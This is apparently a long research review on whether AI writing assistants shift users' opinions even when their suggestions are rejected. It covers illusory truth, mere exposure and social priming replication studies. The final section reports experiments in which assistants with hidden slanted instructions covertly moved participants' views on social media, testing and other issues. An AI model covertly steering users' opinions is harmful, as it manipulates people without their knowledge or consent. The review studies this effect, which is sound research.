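Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 366 effect sizes from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correction for publication bias, the average effect was *g* = 0.37 (95 percent confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), less than half the average for standard anchoring. The correction was needed because small studies reported larger effects than big ones and an earlier review had found significant results in 96 percent of studies. Standardising effects measured within the same people requires the correlation between their ratings of repeated and new statements, and Ye and colleagues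 had to fill in estimates of that correlation for 282 of the 366 effects. Even extreme values for the missing correlations moved the average only between 0.35 and 0.44.

Unlike the claims about incidental anchors, this effect has held up in preregistered work. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, ran a registered replication with 296 American adults. An earlier study had found that repetition did about four times as much for trivia as for conspiracy theories. The replication used trivia and conspiracy theories that people found equally plausible to begin with. Repetition raised ratings by 0.15 points on a six-point scale for the trivia and 0.08 for the conspiracy theories, and the planned test did not find a significant difference between the two. In standardised terms the effects were 0.26 and 0.18. (These figures,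 written *d*z, divide the average gap by how much the gap varies from person to person, so they aren't directly comparable with the *d* of two separate groups.)

Those movements are small compared with the average in TED, the Truth Effect Database, which combines judgment-by-judgment data from 56 studies. The average rise there is about 8 percent of the scale, which would be between 0.4 and 0.5 points out of six. TED only includes studies with openly available data, so it isn't a representative sample. But part of the difference probably comes from the statements. Bowes and Fazio used false statements that people already doubted, with average ratings below 3, and repetition has less effect on claims that seem clearly implausible or clearly plausible. This matters for unaccepted suggestions, since implausibility is one reason people don't accept a suggestion.

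People also differ in how much repetition affects them. In the TED analysis, the standard deviation of the effect across people is about 10 percent of the scale. If the effect is roughly normally distributed, about one person in five would rate repeated statements as less true. These differences seem to last. *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time* (De keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues, 2025) found a trait-like susceptibility in two 33-day experiments.

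### How the effect fades and accumulates

The effect long seemed not to depend on delay, but that conclusion came mostly from comparing studies that used different people, statements and tasks. *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021), a registered report with 567 participants, varied the delay within the same people. Participants first sorted trivia statements into topics such as geography or sport. They then rated a quarter of those statements immediately, a quarter after a day, a quarter after a week and the rest after a month. Each time, they saw the old statements mixed with new ones and rated them on a seven-point scale.

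| Time since first sight | Repeated statements | New statements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 4.80 | 4.12 | 0.68 |
| One day | 4.53 | 4.14 | 0.39 |
| One week | 4.41 | 4.14 | 0.27 |
| One month | 4.28 | 4.14 | 0.14 |

After a month, the gap was still reliably above zero but had shrunk by four-fifths, and more than half of that loss came in the first day. Ratings of new statements hardly changed, so a general rise in scepticism doesn't explain the decline. Explanations based on fluency and familiarity predict a decline, while a rival idea, that people forget where they read a claim and so come to trust it more, predicts that the gap would grow. However, Henderson and colleagues did not design the study to test explanations.

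Ye and colleagues found no such clear decline. Their average was 0.46 with no delay and 0.25 beyond a week, but it didn't fall steadily in between, and most of the differences weren't significant. Henderson's study is better evidence of how long the effect lasts because only the delay changed systematically.

These figures are for a single earlier viewing, but an AI assistant might make the same point dozens of times. Hassan and Barber showed people trivia statements up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another, then asked them a week later to rate the statements' truth on a six-point scale. In the 27-viewing experiment, the average rating was 3.64 for new statements, 4.26 for statements seen once, 4.78 after 9 viewings, 4.72 after 18 and 4.87 after 27. The first viewing therefore produced about half of the total rise, while the last 18 added only 0.09 points.

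Hassan and Barber describe the relationship as logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of exposure adds about the same amount. A logarithmic curve fits better than a straight line, but the averages level off even faster than that. A logarithmic curve drawn through the two endpoints would put statements seen once at about 3.9, well below the actual 4.26. The two analyses included only 51 and 57 people, and the effect of one viewing after a week was about twice what Henderson and colleagues found, so the size of the effect is probably less trustworthy than the shape of the curve.

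Repetition can also backfire when people notice it and suspect a motive. Hassan and Barber describe a study where a newspaper interview repeated one claim about microcredit up to seven times. Repetition increased belief in the claim, but it also made readers trust the speaker less and see the interview as an attempt to persuade them, which tended to lower belief. An assistant that keeps proposing the same argument in one essay could provoke this reaction too.

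### When people check the claim at first sight

Knowing the right answer gives surprisingly little protection against the effect of repetition. In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Brashier, Fazio and colleagues found that repetition made false statements seem truer even when participants demonstrably knew better. They suggest that people sometimes rely on how easily they process a statement (its fluency) and never consult what they know. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) challenges the underlying model, in which fluency dominates, so the details are still in dispute. Even so, a writer who knows enough to spot an error in an AI suggestion may not look for one.

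Someone who rejects a suggestion as false has judged whether it is true, unlike participants who only rate trivia for interest. The closest experimental equivalent is asking people to rate how true each statement is when they first see it. In the meta-analysis, the effect of repetition was 0.10 when people had done this, compared with 0.47 when they had merely read or heard the statements and 0.42 when they had done an unrelated task. The confidence interval for the 0.10 estimate runs from −0.03 to 0.23, so there may be no effect after people have judged the truth.

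Large preregistered experiments also find that repetition makes claims seem truer, unless people first judge the claims' accuracy. Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, showed headlines about COVID-19 to 997 people in India and 1,184 in the Philippines. People who had first rated how interesting the headlines were found repeated false headlines more accurate than new false ones. Among people who had first rated accuracy, the effect disappeared in India and slightly reversed in the Philippines. A further experiment with 239 professional content moderators gave a similar result. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, found the same pattern whether participants saw a lot of advertising or a little.

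But Lin and colleagues measured belief in the same session, and protection may not last. Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2014), in *Initial judgment task and delay of the final validity-rating task*, found no effect ten minutes after people had judged the statements' truth, yet a clear one after a week. An experiment by Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh, in *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth*, suggests who stays protected. Eighty-nine students rated statements for either interest or truth, came back two days later to rate them among new ones, and then took a test that showed which answers they knew. For false statements, the gaps between repeated and new ones on a six-point scale were:

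| First task | Student knew the right answer | Student didn't know it |
|---|---|---|
| Rate interest | +0.20 | +0.14 |
| Rate truth | −0.09 | +0.17 |

Rating a claim's truth first helped only when students knew the correct answer. For example, a student who knew that the cheetah is the fastest land animal, and who had rated whether it was the leopard, was no more inclined to believe the false claim two days later. This was one modest experiment with a short delay, but it fits with the return of the effect in Nadarevic and Erdfelder's study, which used statements of uncertain truth. A writer who knows the research on test scores and rejects the claim as wrong is probably protected from the effect of repetition. If she only finds the claim doubtful, any protection she has that day may be gone by the following week.

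These results are also hard to apply to rejected suggestions because an average near zero could hide two opposite effects. Suppose people initially judge half the statements true and half false, and that seeing them again adds 0.3 points to the ratings of those they called true and subtracts 0.3 from the ratings of those they called false. The average effect is zero, though every rating has moved. Isenbart and Nadarevic, in *When Repetition Fails to Increase Perceived Truth*, found that people do tend to stick to earlier verdicts, but that this tendency could not explain why repeated statements in their experiment seemed less true than new ones.

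The statements that people called false are the ones comparable to a rejected suggestion, but analyzing only those would bias the result, because people would have given them low ratings anyway. Comparing people who didn't accept a suggestion with a whole control group creates the same selection problem.

Even so, the evidence suggests that a claim has more effect on people who read it without checking, whereas a rejected number may influence a writer more if she considered it than if she ignored it. So if a careful writer rejects "About 60 percent of colleges require test scores", the sentence could pull her own estimate towards 60 without seeming any truer to her.

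### Liking what is familiar

Robert Zajonc proposed in 1968 that repeated contact with something initially neutral and unfamiliar is enough to make people like it more. Researchers have since reported the effect for words, symbols, faces and smells, and for the taste of vegetables among young children. The favoured explanation is again fluency, except that here people take ease of processing as a sign of quality rather than truth.

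Liking seems to fall eventually with more repetition. Hassan and Barber cite a meta-analysis by Montoya and colleagues in which liking rises up to about 62 exposures and then falls, and another on advertising in which attitudes improve for about 10 exposures. *Headlines win elections* describes reliable effects at around 10 presentations and reversals for some stimuli at 30 or more, and cites meta-analytic evidence that the effect is smallest at 40. These figures can't all describe one general curve. They come from different mixtures of stimuli, and people presumably get bored of a simple shape sooner than a face. Giving a specific turning point for AI suggestions would therefore be falsely precise.

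We should also be less confident about the size of the mere exposure effect than about that of the illusory truth effect. The curves summarise published experiments, so publication bias may have inflated the averages, as it evidently did for illusory truth. Individual failures to find the effect are weak evidence too. *When Challenging Art Gets Liked* reports no mere exposure effect for painted portraits, but its experiment had 24 participants and could reliably have detected only a fairly large effect. Registered reports with hundreds of participants, like Henderson's on truth, would be stronger evidence than either the curves or individual failures.

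The bigger problem is that these stimuli are so unlike policy positions. People generally have no reason to like or dislike an unfamiliar symbol, so a slight feeling of ease can determine their preference. The woman writing about standardised tests has views on schools, memories of sitting exams and perhaps children of her own. *Headlines win elections* comes closer, reporting an experiment in which mere exposure to invented news coverage changed how people voted. But the candidates were fictitious, so people had little besides familiarity on which to base their choice, and a large effect there would not imply even a small one on somebody's opinion of testing.

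We also shouldn't count every effect of repeated political content as mere exposure. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* reports that people's opinions and voting preferences shift further as they repeatedly see online content biased in the same direction. Such content gives people reasons and selected facts, so they may be learning from it or being misled by it, rather than liking it more because it is familiar.

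A mere exposure effect is more plausible for wording. If an assistant suggests "holistic admissions" every time a person writes about universities, she may come to find the phrase natural even if she always deletes it. She would then like the phrase more without changing her attitude to admissions.

The two effects may also be less separate than their names suggest. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) points out that most experiments on illusory truth ask only about truth. If repetition raised ratings of importance or appeal by the same amount, the effect would not be specific to truth. The paper compares several kinds of rating, but its subjects are language models, so its results can't settle the question for human readers.

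### From trivia to grey text

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have shown people repeated AI-generated claims, let them reject the claims, and then measured how true they seemed. Applying this research to AI suggestions is therefore an inference, safer in some respects than in others.

Paraphrasing a claim shouldn't weaken the effect of repetition much. A language model rarely produces exactly the same sentence twice, but repetition seems to work on meaning as well as wording. Ye and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.63 when the second version kept only the gist and 0.36 when it was word for word. Only 16 effects involved gist and the difference wasn't significant, so this doesn't show that paraphrase is more powerful, but there is no sign that it is weaker. The meaning does have to stay the same. On one version of referential theory, reading "Test scores predict college grades"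 shouldn't make "Test scores predict family income" seem any truer, even though the two sentences share most of their words.

More seriously, the writer may not read the suggestion at all. Two dozen words take about six seconds to read at an ordinary pace, and she may well type sooner than that. In the meta-analysis, the effect was 0.39 when statements were shown for five seconds or less and 0.48 when they were shown for longer, though the difference depended on how the analysts filled in missing data. Even the short displays gave people time to finish a brief sentence of trivia, and participants usually had a task that made them read it. A suggestion that she half notices for a second may not meaningfully expose her to the claim.

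Repetition may make a suggestion seem truer to a writer who is busy with her next sentence, because she may take in what it means without asking whether it is right. Hassan and Barber mention an advertising study in which people who had rated how easy the statements were to understand later showed a larger effect of repetition than people who had rated their truth. Time pressure at the moment of judgment seems to matter less. Nadarevic, Schnuerch and Stegemann (2021), in *Judging fast and slow*, expected it to strengthen the effect, but in three experiments it didn't.

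Labelling the source as an AI could counter the effect of repetition if readers took the label to mean that the claim is false. When experimenters gave participants a cue that the source was unreliable, for instance by telling them that every statement in a female voice was false, repeated statements seemed less true than new ones (*g* = −0.73, from 16 effects). But an AI assistant is often right, so its name can't serve as that kind of cue. The usual notice that "AI can make mistakes" is closer to a general warning that some statements may be false. The meta-analysis found no reliable benefit from such warnings. The effect of repetition was 0.34 when participants were warned as they first saw the statements and 0.44 when they weren't.

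The average of 0.37 is also a poor forecast of the effect in an autocomplete experiment. Almost all of the studies behind it showed each person both old and new statements, so people could feel that some were easier to read than others. Experiments on AI suggestions usually compare people who saw suggestions with people who didn't, and only five effects in the meta-analysis come from that kind of design. Those five average 0.17, with a confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.61, so we know almost nothing about the size of the effect in such designs.

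The other reason is that how true people rate a claim is different from their attitude to the issue. Ye and colleagues left out studies that asked whether people agreed with a statement. Repetition does make contested claims seem truer too. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports this for claims about the climate, and older experiments found it for opinions about welfare and schools. But the writer could find it slightly truer that test scores predict grades and still think that schools should drop the tests because they are unfair. Repetition could change her position only if it depended on the repeated claim.

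Repetition might also make the assistant itself seem more credible. In experiments by Mattavelli, Brambilla and Unkelbach, people found sources more credible after seeing them paired with repeated statements, and in one experiment this extended to new statements from the same sources. In a third experiment, with 180 people, the effect did not appear when participants hadn't rated truth at the start, but it appeared in a larger experiment, with 435 people, whatever their first task had been. If this also happens with machine sources, an assistant could become more believable by repeating claims that its user never accepted.

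## Why did social priming fail to replicate, and what does that predict?

In research on anchoring and repetition, what people see is directly related to what they judge later. A number shifts an estimate on the same scale, and a claim seems truer the second time people see it. In social priming, the two are much less closely related. Reading a few words about old age, for example, is supposed to make students walk more slowly without knowing why. The claim that glimpsing AI text can shift a writer's politics sounds rather similar. Social priming has failed almost every independent test, and whether we should expect the AI claim to fail too depends on why social priming failed.

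### The famous experiments

In 1996 John Bargh and two colleagues asked students to rearrange scrambled words into sentences. Half the students got sets that included words connected with old age, such as "wrinkle" and "bingo". When the students left, someone secretly timed their walk down the hall, and those who had seen the old-age words walked more slowly. Bargh ran the experiment twice, with 30 students each time, and Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) gives the effects as *d* = 1.04 and 0.79. With the larger effect, a random student from the old-age group would walk more slowly than one from the other group about 77% of the time.

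*Behavioral Priming* (Doyen, Klein and colleagues, 2012) repeated the experiment with 120 students in Brussels, using infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch. The walk took 6.27 seconds on average after the old-age words and 6.39 seconds after neutral ones, a tiny difference in the opposite direction from the original result.

Dijksterhuis and van Knippenberg reported in 1998 that people who had imagined being a professor scored 13 percentage points higher on trivia questions than people who had imagined being a soccer hooligan, or 2.6 more correct answers out of 20. O'Donnell, Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report*, combined the results of 23 laboratories that repeated the experiment with 4,493 students in total. Dijksterhuis helped to design the repeat and approved its procedure. The gap between the two groups was 0.14 percentage points, with a confidence interval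 from −0.71 to 1.00.

The third famous cue was a reminder of money, which Vohs and colleagues reported in 2006 makes people work harder on difficult tasks and less willing to help others. In 2013 a team that included Vohs reported that incidental exposure to money also increases support for free markets and inequality. *Do subtle reminders of money change people's political views?* (2015) describes large replications of four of these political effects, with an average *d* of only 0.03, and reports that the original team had left several null effects out of its article. In the project that reproduced standard anchoring, Klein and colleagues found that money didn't make people more supportive of the existing social system and a flag didn't make them more conservative. Ten of the project's 13 effects did replicate, so careless testing is unlikely to explain these two failures.

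The effect of priming on judgments of other people also nearly disappeared in replication. In a 1979 experiment by Srull and Wyer, participants who unscrambled mostly hostile sentences rated a man called Donald about 3 points more hostile, on a scale from 0 to 10, than those who unscrambled mostly neutral ones. The *Registered Replication Report on Srull and Wyer (1979)* found a difference of 0.08 points across 22 laboratories and 5,610 people.

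### Seventy attempts

Famous failures could be unrepresentative. Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, therefore collected every close replication they could find, 70 in all, covering 49 original findings. The average *d* fell from 0.72 in the originals to 0.14 in the replications. But that second average combines two very different sets of results:

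| | Team included an original author | Independent team |
|---|---|---|
| Replications | 18 | 52 |
| Significant in the original direction | 12 | 0 |
| Average *d* | 0.40 | 0.002 |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 0.23 to 0.58 | −0.03 to 0.03 |

If every effect that independent teams tested were exactly zero, chance alone would produce about one significant result in the original direction among 52 attempts, and there would be about a 27 percent probability of getting none. The independent results are therefore what we would expect if none of these effects existed.

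The original authors may have a better record because they know how to produce the effects, but only one of their 12 successes was preregistered. The successful replications were also smaller, with a median of 60 people compared with 132 for the unsuccessful ones, and a real effect should be easier to detect in a larger sample. Some failures may also have gone unpublished. A team that repeats its own experiment can report both versions in one article, as Bargh did, and if the second version fails, the article may never appear.

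Brian Nosek, who has led several large replication projects, told Scientific American that he couldn't name a replicable finding in social priming, though he allowed that one might exist (*What’s Next for Psychology’s Embattled Field of Social Priming*).

### Where did the original effects come from?

Small samples and a preference for positive results are enough to produce large published effects, even if the true effect is zero. With 15 people in each of two groups, the difference between the groups has to reach about 0.75 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If journals publish only significant results, every published experiment of that size will report an effect of at least 0.75. The original studies that Mac Giolla and colleagues reviewed had a median of 57 participants, which puts the threshold at about 0.53. Their average effect of 0.72 is therefore weak evidence that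 the true effects were ever large. When Mac Giolla and colleagues recalculated the original results, several fell just short of significance.

A team can also get a false positive by checking several outcomes or subgroups. If there is no effect and the team runs five independent checks, the chance that at least one comes out significant is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. Something like this seems to have hidden the early failures of the old-age experiment. Two studies from 1998 compared old-age words with neutral ones and found effects of 0.25 and 0.29, neither of them significant. But participants who had also been thinking about the Dutch Queen Mother walked faster, so their article presented the studies as a discovery about contrast. A 2002 article reported slower walking only among highly self-conscious people. Replication Index argues that journals published these results as successful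 demonstrations of when priming works, although none of the studies had reproduced the basic difference.

Experimenters' expectations may also have contributed. In a second experiment, Doyen and colleagues led five student experimenters to expect that the old-age words would slow people down, and five others to expect the opposite. According to the infrared sensors, the words slowed people only when the experimenter expected it (6.95 seconds against 6.52). When the experimenter expected faster walking, the sensors showed practically no difference, but the experimenters' own stopwatches showed one in the direction they expected. This experiment shares the original's weakness of small groups, with 50 participants spread over four. Bargh also maintained that his experimenters hadn't known who had seen which words. We don't know whether expectations produced his result.

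The length of the causal chain may also explain the failures to replicate. The words have to bring old age to mind, old age has to bring slowness to mind, and the idea of slowness has to make the student walk more slowly. If that is the only route and the relationships are linear, the correlations along the chain multiply. Three correlations of 0.3 give 0.3³ = 0.027, which for two equal groups is a *d* of about 0.05, and detecting that reliably would take more than 10,000 people. Even three correlations of 0.5 give a *d* of only 0.25, about a quarter of what Bargh first reported. Social priming could therefore rest on real associations and still have effects far too small to detect in the experiments that reported them.

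### Do the defences hold up?

Defenders of social priming reply that its effects are delicate. A replication may fail because of some difference in the participants, the culture or the procedure that nobody has identified, usually called a hidden moderator. Bargh suggested, for instance, that Belgian students might not associate old age with slowness. (Doyen and colleagues had in fact surveyed 80 people about old age when they adapted the words.)

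If hidden moderators switched a real effect on in some laboratories and off in others, results would vary by more than chance. But sampling error accounts for virtually all of the variation among the 52 independent replications, so hidden moderators could explain the failures only if the conditions had been wrong every time. The professor experiment gave similar results for men and women, and for people tested alone or in groups, although Dijksterhuis's unpublished repeats had suggested that only men showed the effect. Only two of the 23 laboratories had a confidence interval that excluded zero, and in both, the people who had imagined being hooligans did better than those who had imagined being professors.

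Suspicion could spoil the priming effect, but the evidence that it did so in the professor replication is weak. Nearly two-thirds of participants thought that the writing task and the trivia might be connected. Among the third who didn't suspect a link or an influence on their answers, those who imagined a professor scored 2.3 percentage points higher on the trivia than those who imagined a hooligan. With data from all 40 participating laboratories, that difference shrank to 1.2 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. The comparison is also unreliable because people became suspicious after the writing task. If imagining professors and imagining hooligans arouse suspicion in different kinds of people, removing the suspicious ones leaves two groups that are no longer comparable. The same problem arises when researchers pick out people who didn't accept an AI suggestion.

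Vohs offered a more specific defence of money priming. Money might make the economic system more salient and so increase support for it, but it might also make people feel self-sufficient and less in need of defending the system. A theory that includes both effects can fit any result unless it specifies in advance which effect will be stronger. *A Fresh Look on Money Priming* did predict that the effect depends on how people see their own social status. FORRT's entry for the paper lists one replication attempt, in which none of the four predicted interactions was significant.

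Some defenders of social priming have suggested that independent teams lack the necessary skill. That explanation requires the skill to be very rare, because more than 160 researchers took part in the independent replications.

Several meta-analyses have found a priming effect, but averaging can't correct for failed studies that are missing from the literature, and statistical corrections depend on assumptions about what is missing. *A comprehensive meta-analysis of money priming* (Lodder, Ong and colleagues, 2019) found an average effect of *g* = 0.31 across 246 experiments. The average was 0.42 in published experiments, 0.15 in unpublished ones and 0.01 in the 47 preregistered ones. *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming* (Shanks and Vadillo, 2021) cites the same meta-analysis as showing that 62 percent of the standard experiments had positive results, compared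 with 11 percent of the preregistered ones. A broader meta-analysis from 2023 concluded that priming is real, but the average effect in its preregistered studies was only 0.02, according to Replication Index.

However, 38 of the 47 preregistered money experiments measured support for the existing social system, so the 0.01 figure mostly reflects that outcome. In 13 laboratory experiments, people physically handled money and researchers then measured their behaviour. The average effect there was still large (0.77) after correction for publication bias, but the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 1.46. Only one experiment that measured behaviour of any kind was preregistered. The effect of handling money may be the most likely to replicate, but counting banknotes is not a subtle cue.

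Independent teams tested 35 of the 49 findings. These weren't a random sample of the field, and sceptics may have chosen findings they already doubted, so the failed replications don't prove that every social priming effect is false. But they make it unreasonable to assume that an untested effect is real.

### What survived

Semantic priming, the older and narrower sense of priming, is well established. In the standard task, people decide as quickly as they can whether a string of letters is a word. *On the psychology of environmental preferences* explains that they recognise "nurse" faster after "doctor" than after "airplane". The usual explanation is that memory links related concepts, so activating one partly activates those linked to it.

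It makes sense that word priming replicates better than social priming. Going from "doctor" to "nurse" takes a single mental step, and people respond almost at once. Each person also completes many trials with both related and unrelated words, so slow readers are compared with themselves. If people's scores in the two conditions correlate at 0.8, measuring everyone in both conditions gives a tenth of the error variance of splitting the same number of people into two groups. Replication Index makes a similar distinction between cognitive priming experiments that measure the same people repeatedly, which replicate well, and social priming experiments that compare separate groups on a single outcome, which do not.

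We can't credit the better results to the design alone, because the two kinds of experiment also test different claims. Mac Giolla and colleagues had to exclude studies that compared people with themselves, since most didn't report enough statistics. We therefore can't use their tally to judge whether social priming would replicate better in such a design.

In the old-age experiment, the words apparently brought old age to mind but didn't make participants walk more slowly. Doyen and colleagues asked participants to choose which of four pictures matched the theme of the sentences, and those who had seen the old-age words picked the elderly person more often than chance would predict.

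### What predicts a successful repeat?

Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues retested 274 claims in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences*, which gives the best recent baseline. The median correlation in their replications was 0.4 times the original. The ratio for psychology alone was almost the same, with a median of 0.11 in replications and 0.29 in the originals. Earlier projects had found replicated effects about half as large as the originals. A sensible first guess is therefore that a new finding will keep 40 to 50 percent of its effect size when replicated. Social priming did much worse, with a ratio of about 0.2 across all replications and practically zero across independent ones. Some shrinkage would happen even in an honest and careful field, because the project retested only positive results, which include more chance overestimates than underestimates.

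People seem to judge fairly well which claims will replicate. In the research programme behind that project, two groups of human forecasters tried to do this, one using structured discussion and the other prediction markets. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that their best methods were right 76 and 78 percent of the time. Guessing would have been right about half the time, since about half of the claims replicated. Three automated methods were not consistently successful, but the programme began in 2019, so this is little guide to what current AI models could do. The programme also found only weak relations between different measures of a study's credibility, so no single item on a checklist is enough to judge replicability.

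The original *p*-value can help predict whether an effect will replicate. If the original estimate is exactly right and a new team repeats the study with the same number of people, the repeat has only a 50 percent chance of being significant when the original *p*-value was 0.05, and about an 80 percent chance when it was 0.005. Among the social priming studies, lower original *p*-values went with somewhat more successful replications, but the relation wasn't statistically significant. All of those successes came from teams that included an original author, so they are poor evidence about what predicts success for other teams.

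Claims that an effect appears only for certain people deserve more suspicion than claims about everybody. Detecting a difference of a given size between two equal subgroups takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of that size. Researchers rarely recruit that many, and they have many possible subgroups to try. In the money-priming meta-analysis, experiments designed to test such interactions had an average effect of 0.52, compared with 0.27 for the rest. Part of that gap could be real, because Lodder and colleagues counted only the subgroup expected to show the larger effect. But a small subgroup also needs a large effect to reach significance.

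Priming seems to require attention to the cue, but attention won't produce an effect if the cue has no real bearing on the outcome. Doyen and colleagues cite neuroscience research suggesting that semantic priming requires both a strong stimulus and attention to it. The professor experiment provided plenty of both, because participants spent five minutes writing about their imagined life, yet it had no effect on trivia scores.

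Comparing a subtle cue with its obvious counterpart can also show that a reported effect is implausibly large. Shanks and Vadillo discuss research on hints about achievement, such as showing call-centre workers a photograph of a woman winning a race. One meta-analysis found an average effect of *d* = 0.68 for such hints in workplaces and similar settings. Openly setting people a goal has an average effect of only 0.34, in a much larger set of studies. A photograph of a runner is unlikely to do twice as much as telling people what to aim for. Shanks and Vadillo found signs of publication bias and low power in the studies of hints.

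Whether an experiment takes place online or in a laboratory, and in which country, appears to matter less. Klein and colleagues found that these differences mostly didn't predict the size of the 13 effects they tested.

### Which record does AI text inherit?

Suppose an experiment finds that people who saw AI suggestions favouring standardised testing, but accepted none, end up supporting it 0.5 standard deviations more than people who saw no suggestions. If the effect shrinks as much as a typical finding does when repeated, a replication will find about 0.2 standard deviations. If it is a case of social priming, an independent replication will probably find no effect.

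Some features of the experiment put it in the riskier category. It compares separate groups on a single answer, because a person can form a first opinion on testing only once. Researchers also have some freedom in how they define the subgroup of people who accept no suggestions. Finally, the first report of any effect comes from the team that discovered it, and social priming effects vanished when other teams ran the experiments.

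In other ways the experiment is quite different. The suggestion and the question are both about testing, so there are far fewer steps from cue to outcome than from the word "wrinkle" to a student's walking speed. The suggestion may also contain a reason, which words about old age do not. The autocomplete study that reported shifts among people who didn't accept suggestions had about 50 times as many participants as either of Bargh's experiments. Software can also present the suggestions to everyone in the same way, which leaves little room for an experimenter's expectations to influence the results, though participants may still guess what the study is about.

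The forecast therefore depends on whether the writer reads the suggestion. If she does, the experiment is more like a study of brief persuasive messages than one of social priming, and it is reasonable to expect the effect to shrink by the usual amount when replicated. If the grey text disappears before she has taken it in, the suggestion is more like the phone name that did not change sales estimates, and we should expect an effect close to zero.

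We can't tell which case applies from people's reports that they didn't notice the influence. Doyen and colleagues distinguish three things that a person may be unaware of: the stimulus, their own response, and the link between them. In their first experiment, 96 percent of participants saw no link between the sentences and their walking, although many could pick out the theme when shown the pictures. Similarly, a writer can read a suggestion in full, know what she now thinks about testing, and deny that the suggestion influenced her opinion. People are often wrong about why they hold an opinion, including opinions they formed by reading a good argument. She could deny the influence even if she had learned from the suggestion, so her denial isn't evidence of anything like social priming.

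Calling the effect "priming" doesn't help either, because the word covers both semantic priming, as in the nurse example, and social priming, as in the professor example. If grey text about fairness makes the word "fairness" come to mind sooner as the writer composes her next sentence, that is close to semantic priming, and there is good reason to expect it to replicate. A change in her opinion of testing would be less like semantic priming. An argument for testing might change her opinion, but social priming implies that the words alone should be enough, so a suggestion that used the same words without making any argument would change it too. Independent teams have looked for this kind of effect 52 times without success.

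## Do attitudes shift when a writer accepts none of the suggested text?

Most of the direct evidence on this question comes from one group of researchers. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to a post on a mock-up of Reddit with at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-3, with a hidden instruction to argue either that social media is good for society (508 participants) or that it is bad (491). About a second and a half after a participant stopped typing, a suggestion began to appear letter by letter and grew to at least two sentences. Participants could accept it one word at a time with the tab key.

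In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those who wrote with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35 percent of the control group (*d* = 0.22). The critical assistant shifted opinions the other way by a similar amount (*d* = 0.19).

About one in four participants who had a writing assistant accepted none of its text. Jakesch and colleagues did not report a separate attitude shift for this group, so their experiment does not show whether exposure alone changes attitudes. People who seemed to agree with the assistant accepted more of its text than people who seemed to disagree. But the researchers did not ask for opinions before the task, because stating a position might have committed participants to it. Participants instead reported afterward what they had thought at the start, and the assistant had shifted these recollections too, by 14 percent of a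 standard deviation. Someone who accepted a lot of text praising social media may have come to believe that they had always liked it. The true link between disagreement and rejection may therefore be weaker than it looks.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues, four of whom had worked on the 2023 study, followed it with two preregistered experiments. The first, with 1,485 people, was about standardised testing. On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the slanted assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone. A third group read a fixed list of AI-written arguments for testing before writing without an assistant.

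The second experiment had 1,097 participants and used a newer model, GPT-4. Each participant wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, the assistant's suggestions leaned liberal on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms and conservative on the other two. Participants had given their opinions weeks earlier. The opinions of those who had the assistant moved towards its side, and the control group's didn't change.

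In one example from Science News Explores' *Sneaky*, the assistant followed the words "In my view" with a suggestion that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. So at least some suggestions gave reasons as well as opinions.

Across the three experiments, slanted assistants shifted opinion on six topics and in both political directions. This is good evidence that writing with such an assistant changes the answers people give shortly afterwards. It is much less clear whether it changes the answers of people who reject every suggestion.

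### What does "even including" mean?

Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* and Science News Explores both reported that attitudes moved towards the AI's position even among people who used none of its text. The lead author, Williams-Ceci, put it slightly differently, telling Dolan that attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions", so mere exposure "may be enough".

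A finding that attitudes shift even when writers accept none of the suggested text could mean that the non-acceptors themselves shifted, or that the whole group, including non-acceptors, shifted on average. Including them is the right way to analyse a randomised experiment, but we can learn almost nothing about non-acceptors in particular from the resulting average.

Suppose the average shift was 0.45 points and 30 percent of people accepted nothing. Write *N* for the average shift among non-acceptors and *A* for the average shift among everyone else. Then

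0.7*A* + 0.3*N* = 0.45

and many pairs of values fit:

| Shift among non-acceptors (*N*) | Shift among people who accepted some text (*A*) |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.30 | 0.51 |
| 0 | 0.64 |
| −0.20 | 0.73 |

Exposure alone may have had no effect, provided that people who accepted some text moved by 0.64 points, which is quite believable. The suggestions may even have moved people who accepted none of the text in the opposite direction.

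None of the news reports gives the non-acceptors' shift separately. If the three groups in the testing experiment were about the same size, roughly 150 people accepted nothing. With a standard deviation of one point, the margin of error for a comparison between them and the control group would be about ±0.18 points. If that comparison also found a shift of 0.45, chance would be a poor explanation, but the comparison would still have a more basic flaw.

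### Who accepts nothing?

Writers choose whether to accept suggestions, so random assignment doesn't make those who accept none comparable to the control group. The control group also includes people who would have rejected every suggestion, but researchers can't identify them. Comparing the two groups therefore introduces selection bias, since any difference in attitudes may reflect which writers reject suggestions rather than the effect of seeing them.

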